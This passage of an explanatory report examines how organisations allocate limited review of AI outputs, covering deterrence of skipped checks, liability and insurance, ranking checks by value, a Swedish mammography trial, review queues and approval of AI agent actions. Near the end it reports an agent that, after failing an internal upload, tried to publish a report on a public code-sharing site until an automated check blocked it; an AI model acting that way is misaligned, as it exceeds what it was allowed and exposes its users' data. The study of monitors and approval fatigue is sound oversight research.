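*v* × *p* × *d* × *F* > *k*

and the penalty has to exceed 2,500 minutes' pay, or about a week's wages. If the error rate fell to 0.4%, it would have to exceed ten weeks' wages. Audits that work well for estimating error rates can therefore be too weak to deter skipping.

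Planted errors help here too, but penalising each miss would be unfair to a conscientious reviewer who catches only 60%. The office could act only when someone misses five in a row. A reviewer who approves everything will always miss all five, while a conscientious one has about a 1% chance of doing so. Someone who checks only half the decisions has a 17% chance, so the rule is better at catching reviewers who never check than those who sometimes skip.

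Deterrence also requires that reviewers have time to check. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled. A reviewer who checks everything properly under such a load may have to work unpaid overtime, which raises the cost of honesty well above *k*. Penalties would then punish reviewers for a staff shortage that only their employer can fix.

### When unchecked work is profitable

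A firm has the same temptation as its reviewers if other people bear the cost of its errors. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this temptation will grow because automation is getting cheaper faster than verification. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost of verifying it is

*w* × *t* / *S*

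where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes for the truth about an output to emerge, and *S* is the expert's experience. More experience makes verification cheaper only if wages rise less than in proportion. The two costs divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

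As automation gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. If verification costs don't fall as well, more tasks enter the runaway risk zone, where a firm can produce the work cheaply but can't afford to check it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to release such work anyway if their share of the expected harm is less than the cost of verification.

The office's contract clauses show how this can happen even when checking is feasible. Checking a clause is worthwhile for the office if an error would take up more than 2,500 minutes of its time. If clients bear three-quarters of the 6,000 minutes lost to an error, the office loses only 1,500, so it saves money by releasing the clauses unchecked. A competitor that keeps checking has higher costs and may lose business. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that, for this reason, Catalini doubts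 that rules restricting AI to assisting human workers would hold.

### Are checking costs falling too?

The argument depends on verification staying expensive, but formal proofs and AI reviewers have already made some checks much cheaper. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI lowers this cost, but warn that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the system it checks. The correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two companies' models supports that concern. Checkers that run calculations or consult records the first system didn't have might still catch errors it missed.

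The paper's definition of human verification is a harder problem for its argument. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a software test, the paper classifies it as execution instead of human verification. The checks that remain are hard to automate by definition. The theory doesn't answer the important question of how much of the economy's work stays in that category.

The formula may also exaggerate the cost of a check. An investment can take ten years to succeed or fail, but an analyst can examine the business plan in a day. The long wait makes it hard to learn how many errors the analyst misses and gives those errors time to do harm, so it affects *d* and *C* more than *k*. The gap between automation and verification will probably widen for work such as strategy, where nobody can define a right answer in advance, and may narrow for work with a precise specification.

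### Losing the next generation of reviewers

Even if checking tools improve, somebody has to know enough to use them. Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing routine work, such as drafting standard contracts, which is often the first work that firms automate. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "missing junior loop". In their model, expertise grows through education and practice together and fades without them. If practice stops, expertise eventually disappears, even if people keep studying. If education and practice have equal weight, and practice time falls by three-quarters while study time stays the same, expertise eventually halves.

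Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where firms used AI mainly to replace work rather than assist it. This fits the theory, but the figure measures employment, not the ability to catch errors. Experienced staff may lose skills too. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues found that experienced endoscopists became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after routine exposure to AI.

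No single firm has a strong reason to prevent the shortage. A firm that gives juniors routine work pays for their slower output, and a competitor can hire them once they are trained. Experts also have a reason to withhold corrections, which become training data for systems that may replace them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", though they expect most experts to sell their corrections anyway, since someone else will if they don't.

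The paper's main remedy is simulated practice. An office could start by having juniors review old outputs with known errors, then showing them what they missed. This would cost more than the old apprenticeship, in which juniors learned while doing work that clients paid for.

### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a firm a reason to check by making it pay for harm to others. Suppose again that clients bear 4,500 of the 6,000 minutes lost to a faulty clause, and the office bears the other 1,500. If one harmed client in three can prove the fault and recover the full loss, the office owes compensation worth 1,500 minutes on average. This brings its total loss to 3,000 minutes, which is enough to make checking worthwhile. If only one client in five can prove the fault, the total is 2,400, and the office still does better by not checking. Making records of AI work easier to audit could therefore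 change the firm's decision by helping more clients prove fault, even if damages stayed the same.

A firm can't pay more than it has, so clients may not believe a small firm's promise to compensate them for errors. Insurance makes the promise credible but can give the firm less reason to check. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) studies firms that use such promises to show that their staff can still catch AI errors. The promise costs less for a careful firm, which has to pay out less often.

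Suppose two firms each promise to pay clients $100,000 for any faulty job, and their AI systems err on 2% of jobs. One firm spends $500 per job on a check that catches 60% of the errors, and the other doesn't check. If clients can prove every fault, the first firm expects to pay out $800 per job and the second $2,000. The check saves $1,200 per job, so it is worth buying. Now suppose an insurer covers 80% of each payout and charges both firms the same premium. The check then saves the firm only $240 per job, which is less than the $500 it costs.

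The insurer can restore the incentive by identifying careful firms and charging them less. Bauer points out that an insurer can inspect training logs, staffing rosters and records of drills, which clients rarely see. In the paper's model, insurance without audits doesn't widen the range of jobs for which a given promise can distinguish careful firms from careless ones. This result is theoretical, and Bauer works for a compliance consultancy, which might benefit from more auditing.

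Bauer reports that insurance policies designed for AI liability appeared in 2025 and 2026, while some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. A firm with such an exclusion has to pay for its own AI errors, which gives it a stronger reason to check. But if the firm goes bankrupt, its clients bear the loss.

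## Dividing limited review time among tasks

An office that bears the full cost of its errors has good reason to make every check that saves more than it costs, but it may not have the time. In the imaginary office, checking all the refund decisions and contract clauses takes 65 hours a week, and a full-time reviewer has about 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Both kinds of check pass the break-even test, so the office needs to know which checks prevent the most harm per minute.

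### Ranking checks by value per minute

Checking one output prevents *p* × *d* × *C* minutes of harm on average and takes *k* minutes. Each minute of checking therefore prevents

*p* × *d* × *C* / *k*

minutes of harm. A check pays for itself when this figure is above 1. The table gives the figures for a perfect reviewer.

| Output | Harm prevented per check | Time per check | Harm prevented per minute |
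|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 4.0 |
| Refund decisions | 8 minutes | 3 minutes | 2.7 |
| Meeting summaries | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 0.25 |

This order is the reverse of the order by error rate. The office should follow it because it prevents more harm in the same review time. Checking ten refund decisions takes half an hour and prevents 80 minutes of harm. Checking one contract clause in the same half hour would prevent 120, so switching to the clause gains 40 minutes. The office can keep making such switches until no check it leaves out would prevent more harm per minute of review than a check it makes. The reviewer then spends the whole week on clauses, checking 80 of them and preventing 9,600 minutes of harm.

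The office can use its review time better if it can tell which refunds are doubtful. Suppose the AI system gives low confidence scores to 60 of the 300 refunds, and these contain 8 of the 12 errors. The next table ranks the week's outputs, with separate groups for these refunds and for the summaries of meetings with bad sound.

| Outputs, in order of priority | Error rate | Time to check them all | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per minute |
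|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 doubtful refunds | 13.3% | 180 minutes | 1,600 minutes | 8.9 |
| 100 contract clauses | 2% | 3,000 minutes | 12,000 minutes | 4.0 |
| 60 summaries, bad sound | 30% | 240 minutes | 360 minutes | 1.5 |
| 240 other refunds | 1.7% | 720 minutes | 800 minutes | 1.1 |
| 540 other summaries | 2.2% | 2,160 minutes | 240 minutes | 0.1 |

The reviewer should start with the 60 doubtful refunds, which take 180 minutes. The remaining 2,220 minutes are enough to check 74 clauses, which prevents 8,880 minutes of harm. Together, the refund and clause checks prevent 10,480 minutes of harm. Checking the same 38% of every group would also take 2,400 minutes but would prevent about 5,714 minutes of harm, a little over half as much.

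### Why each further hour buys less

Because the reviewer does the most valuable checks first, later hours prevent less harm. In the table, each of the first three hours prevents almost nine hours of harm, and each of the next 50 prevents four. After 69 hours only the ordinary summaries are left, and an hour of checking them prevents about seven minutes of harm. Yu and colleagues prove that when all reviews take the same time and their number is fixed, the best policy is to review the cases with the largest expected savings, and each extra review saves no more than the one before.

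The office can also use the ranking to estimate the value of more review time. With 40 hours of review a week, it leaves 26 clauses unread. Reading them would take another 13 hours and prevent 52 hours of harm, so the office should consider paying for a part-time reviewer before it accepts the 40-hour limit.

Ranking checks by value per minute is a shortcut that can miss the best combination. Suppose 20 minutes remain, and the office can choose between a ten-minute check that prevents 60 minutes of harm and a twenty-minute check that prevents 100. Following the ranking, the office would do the shorter check and have too little time left for the longer one, which would have prevented more harm. Computer scientists call finding the best combination a knapsack problem. The shortcut loses at most the value of the first check that doesn't fit, which is little in a week of several hundred short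 checks.

A reviewer can also shorten each check. Suppose the office spends its 40 hours on clauses alone, and a thirty-minute check catches 60% of errors. Reading 80 clauses for 30 minutes each prevents 5,760 minutes of harm. Under the search model, a reviewer finds more errors in the first minutes of a check than in later ones. Reading all 100 clauses for 24 minutes each would then lower the catch rate to 52% but prevent about 6,200 minutes of harm. If the reviewer had to read a long background file before each clause, fewer and longer checks might be better.

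### When the reviewer misses rare errors

The figure of 10,480 minutes is based on the assumption that the reviewer catches every error. People often miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so suppose the reviewer catches 80% of errors in the doubtful refunds and the summaries with bad sound, where errors are common, and 50% in the other groups.

The same week's work now prevents 5,720 minutes of harm, 1,280 from the refunds and 4,440 from the clauses. Checking 38% of every group would prevent about 3,080, so ranking still prevents nearly twice as much. But an office that assumed checking catches every error would expect 4,520 minutes of harm to remain each week, when the true figure would be 9,280.

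The order of the groups doesn't change in this example, although the 240 other refunds drop below the break-even point. If the reviewer caught fewer than 30% of the errors in clauses, the summaries with bad sound would move ahead of the clauses, even though an error in a clause does 300 times as much harm. The office would then do better to improve the check on clauses, for example by giving the reviewer a precedent to compare them with, than to move her to the summaries.

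### What a ranking leaves out

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI answers by a similar formula. They multiply the probability that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how easily someone could correct it, then divide by the cost of review. They tested the formula on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and there was enough capacity to review 144.

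Ranking by the probability of error alone and ranking by the full formula both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. The source documents were enough to correct about 102 of the wrong answers chosen by the full formula, compared with about 43 of those chosen by probability alone. However, no people took part, and the researchers assigned each type of error its impact and ease of correction. Their measure also doesn't count the benefit of withholding a wrong answer that nobody can correct, although an office could withhold one.

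The full formula left more severe errors unreviewed. In one run, it never selected an answer that overstated the scope of its source, because such errors are hard to correct. A ranking by *p* × *d* × *C* / *k* has the same tendency, since a low catch rate lowers a group's rank. An office that follows the ranking for months may stop checking for the errors its reviewers are worst at finding.

A review is also worth little if nothing the reviewer might find would change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared two ways of ranking cases for review, using 25 combinations of a human reader and a task. The first ranking was based on how much the reader's view was predicted to improve the decision, and the second only on how close the model was to choosing differently. The first was better at every review budget under one set of rewards, and led or tied at most budgets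 under a second. It had no systematic advantage under a third set, which served as a control. Predicting what a reviewer will add therefore helps only in some settings, and an office could start with the simpler ranking.

Rankings based on a model's outputs can also miss confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied how to choose which AI answers to financial questions a person should review. When a person could review 20% of the answers, these rankings caught only 7% to 25% of the answers that were wrong but confident, compared with about 20% for random selection. Scores based on the model's internal states caught 26% to 40%, but an office that buys access to a model from a supplier usually can't see those states.

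The office should therefore set aside some time to audit a random sample of the outputs that the ranking leaves unchecked. Suppose it spends two of its 40 hours on 40 of the 240 refunds that the confidence scores rated as safe. It can then check 70 clauses instead of 74, which lets through another 480 minutes of harm, while the audits catch errors that would have caused about 133 minutes of harm. With a perfect reviewer, the total harm prevented that week falls from 10,480 minutes to about 10,130.

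In return, the office finds out if the scores stop working. Normally, fewer than one of the 40 audited refunds would be wrong on average. If a change to the AI system raised the error rate among the "safe" refunds to 7.5%, the average would be three. If the office picks the clauses it reads at random, they already serve as a random sample and need no separate audit. The same isn't true of the summaries, so a few of the audits should go to them.

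### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that ranking can work comes from breast cancer screening. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women screened have cancer. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's interim report. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher. It flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious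 false alarm.

The interim results, from the first 80,033 women, showed a 44.3% cut in the number of readings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same cut, 44.2%, for the full trial. The table combines that paper's results with the final ones from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The two groups were almost the same size.

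| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They matter most for judging safety because the reduced reading might have caused some of the misses. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but chance could explain the difference, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial achieved its aim of ruling out a rise of more than 20%.

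The interim results also show how unevenly cancers were spread across the scores. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, which gives the following reading times for each cancer found.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 33 minutes |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4 hours |
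| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 100 hours |

It makes sense to concentrate second readings on examinations with the top score, because a second reading is likely to find the most cancers where cancers are common. But these figures are averages for all the reading in each group, so they don't show how many of the 208 cancers only the second radiologist found, or how many a second reading of the other examinations would have found.

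The trial doesn't show that examinations with low AI scores could go unread either, because a radiologist read every one. Missing a cancer is harmful enough that reading them all could be worthwhile, even in the group where it took 100 hours to find one.

Something besides the ranking must have contributed to the higher detection rate, because readings fell by almost half. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and the marks on suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to make radiologists more alert in the high-risk group, where one examination in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis, and less prone to false alarms in the others. That would counteract the low-prevalence effect. However, the trial didn't test the scores, the marks and the reduced reading separately.

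Showing reviewers a wrong confidence score could be harmful. Lijo cites an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading information about a code change made AI reviewers miss bugs. Removing the information restored their performance, but warning them about it didn't. An office that isn't sure of its confidence scores could use them to choose which outputs to review but hide them from reviewers.

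The trial took place at one centre with experienced radiologists, one type of scanner and one AI system. Two other prospective studies had results in the same direction, but these were weaker or came from a different setting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that cancer detection was about the same as with standard reading when AI replaced one of two radiologists, and rose by 13.8% when AI supported single readers in Korea. The review advises against averaging the three results because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

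### When work waits for a reviewer

The office's plan treats the week's outputs as a single batch. In practice, outputs arrive one after another, and those that need a reviewer form a queue. Suppose the reviewer can check 20 refunds an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where both arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from a refund's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (20 − arrivals per hour)

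hours. With 16 arrivals an hour, that is 15 minutes. With 19 arrivals it is an hour, and with 20 or more the queue grows without limit. An office that plans to use every minute of its reviewer's time should therefore expect long delays. Near full capacity, sending one more refund to review also delays the others, and this delay is part of the cost of the check, *k*. It follows that the office should send fewer outputs to review when the queue is long, and more when it is short.

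Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem for social media platforms, where posts arrive faster than moderators can read them. Most research on learning to defer assumes that a person answers immediately and that each request carries a fixed penalty. In their model, the algorithm has to decide what to do with each post before any review, whether to send it to a moderator, and which post in the queue the moderator should read next. The algorithm's choices create the delay and also determine what it can learn, because moderators judge only the posts it sends them.

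At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers doubled their output in ten months, as the company had asked. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Reviews slowed as the load on reviewers grew. Among changes that got a written comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth went from taking at least 63 hours between first commit and merge to taking at least 114 during 2025.

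By 2026 the delays for all changes together had fallen again because far fewer changes received a written human comment. The share of merged changes with such a comment fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%. Reviewers had not caught up, since the slowest tenth of changes with a comment still took at least 73 hours. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. An office that tracks only its average turnaround time could conclude that its reviewers are working faster when more work is bypassing them.

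It is harder to tell whether the company skipped human review for the right changes. Changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, so the label doesn't seem to have determined which changes were reviewed. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, which could mean that the skipped reviews would have caught few errors, or that human reviewers had never caught many of the errors that lead to a reversal. These explanations have opposite implications for how much review time the company should restore, and audits of unreviewed changes would help distinguish them.

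*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use got a formal review from another person. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among people who run whole fleets of AI agents, the review rate was already lower than others' in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it then fell from about 50% to below 30%.

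Few developers seem to use AI to decide what to review first. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 25% used it to choose which changes to focus on and 13% to choose between pull requests.

### Approving what agents do

AI agents take actions, which need a different kind of check from written work. A reviewer can check a contract clause any time before the contract is signed, but an agent's action takes effect at once, so the office has to decide whether a person approves it beforehand or reviews the result later.

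If someone can easily undo an action, a later check is usually enough. When an agent edits files in a separate copy of a project, a reviewer can read all the edits at the end and discard the bad ones. Approving each edit in advance would take longer and prevent little extra harm. But a check has to come before the action to be of much use when the agent could pay a refund to the wrong person, delete the only copy of a database or email a confidential report to a customer.

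Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions that agents took through the company's public API. An AI model judged that 73% of the actions had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, someone who had to approve every action would review 125 actions for each irreversible one.

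If an agent takes 200 steps to complete a task and each step takes 15 seconds to approve, approving all of them takes 50 minutes. If two steps are irreversible, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each of those instead and save 40 minutes. The office should also rank the irreversible steps by harm, since an email that confirms a meeting is as irreversible as one that leaks a customer list. It also has to allow for harm that builds up over several steps. An agent that misreads a delivery record early on may later present a plausible but wrong case for refusing payment, so the reviewer needs to see the record as well as the proposed decision.

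Frequent requests for approval also make people less attentive, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Human judgement may be better spent on plans, because there are fewer of them and a wrong approach is still easy to change at that stage.

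An experiment gives stronger evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

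The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so people might be more careful when their own work is at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, and a check that also stopped many safe ones would waste time. Still, even if the true catch rate were twice the reported 13.6%, most approval requests would be a poor use of review time.

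Hurried human approval also added little to the automated check. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected 143, but auto mode also blocked 137 of those. The human check therefore caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, which raised the total to 943.

Experienced users are less likely than new users to approve each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which is a sensible use of time for reversible steps but comes too late for irreversible ones.

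Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical, but they may also give an agent more opportunities to do serious damage.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Its automated check concentrates on actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That review can catch more than the testers did only if requests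 are rare enough that people read them.
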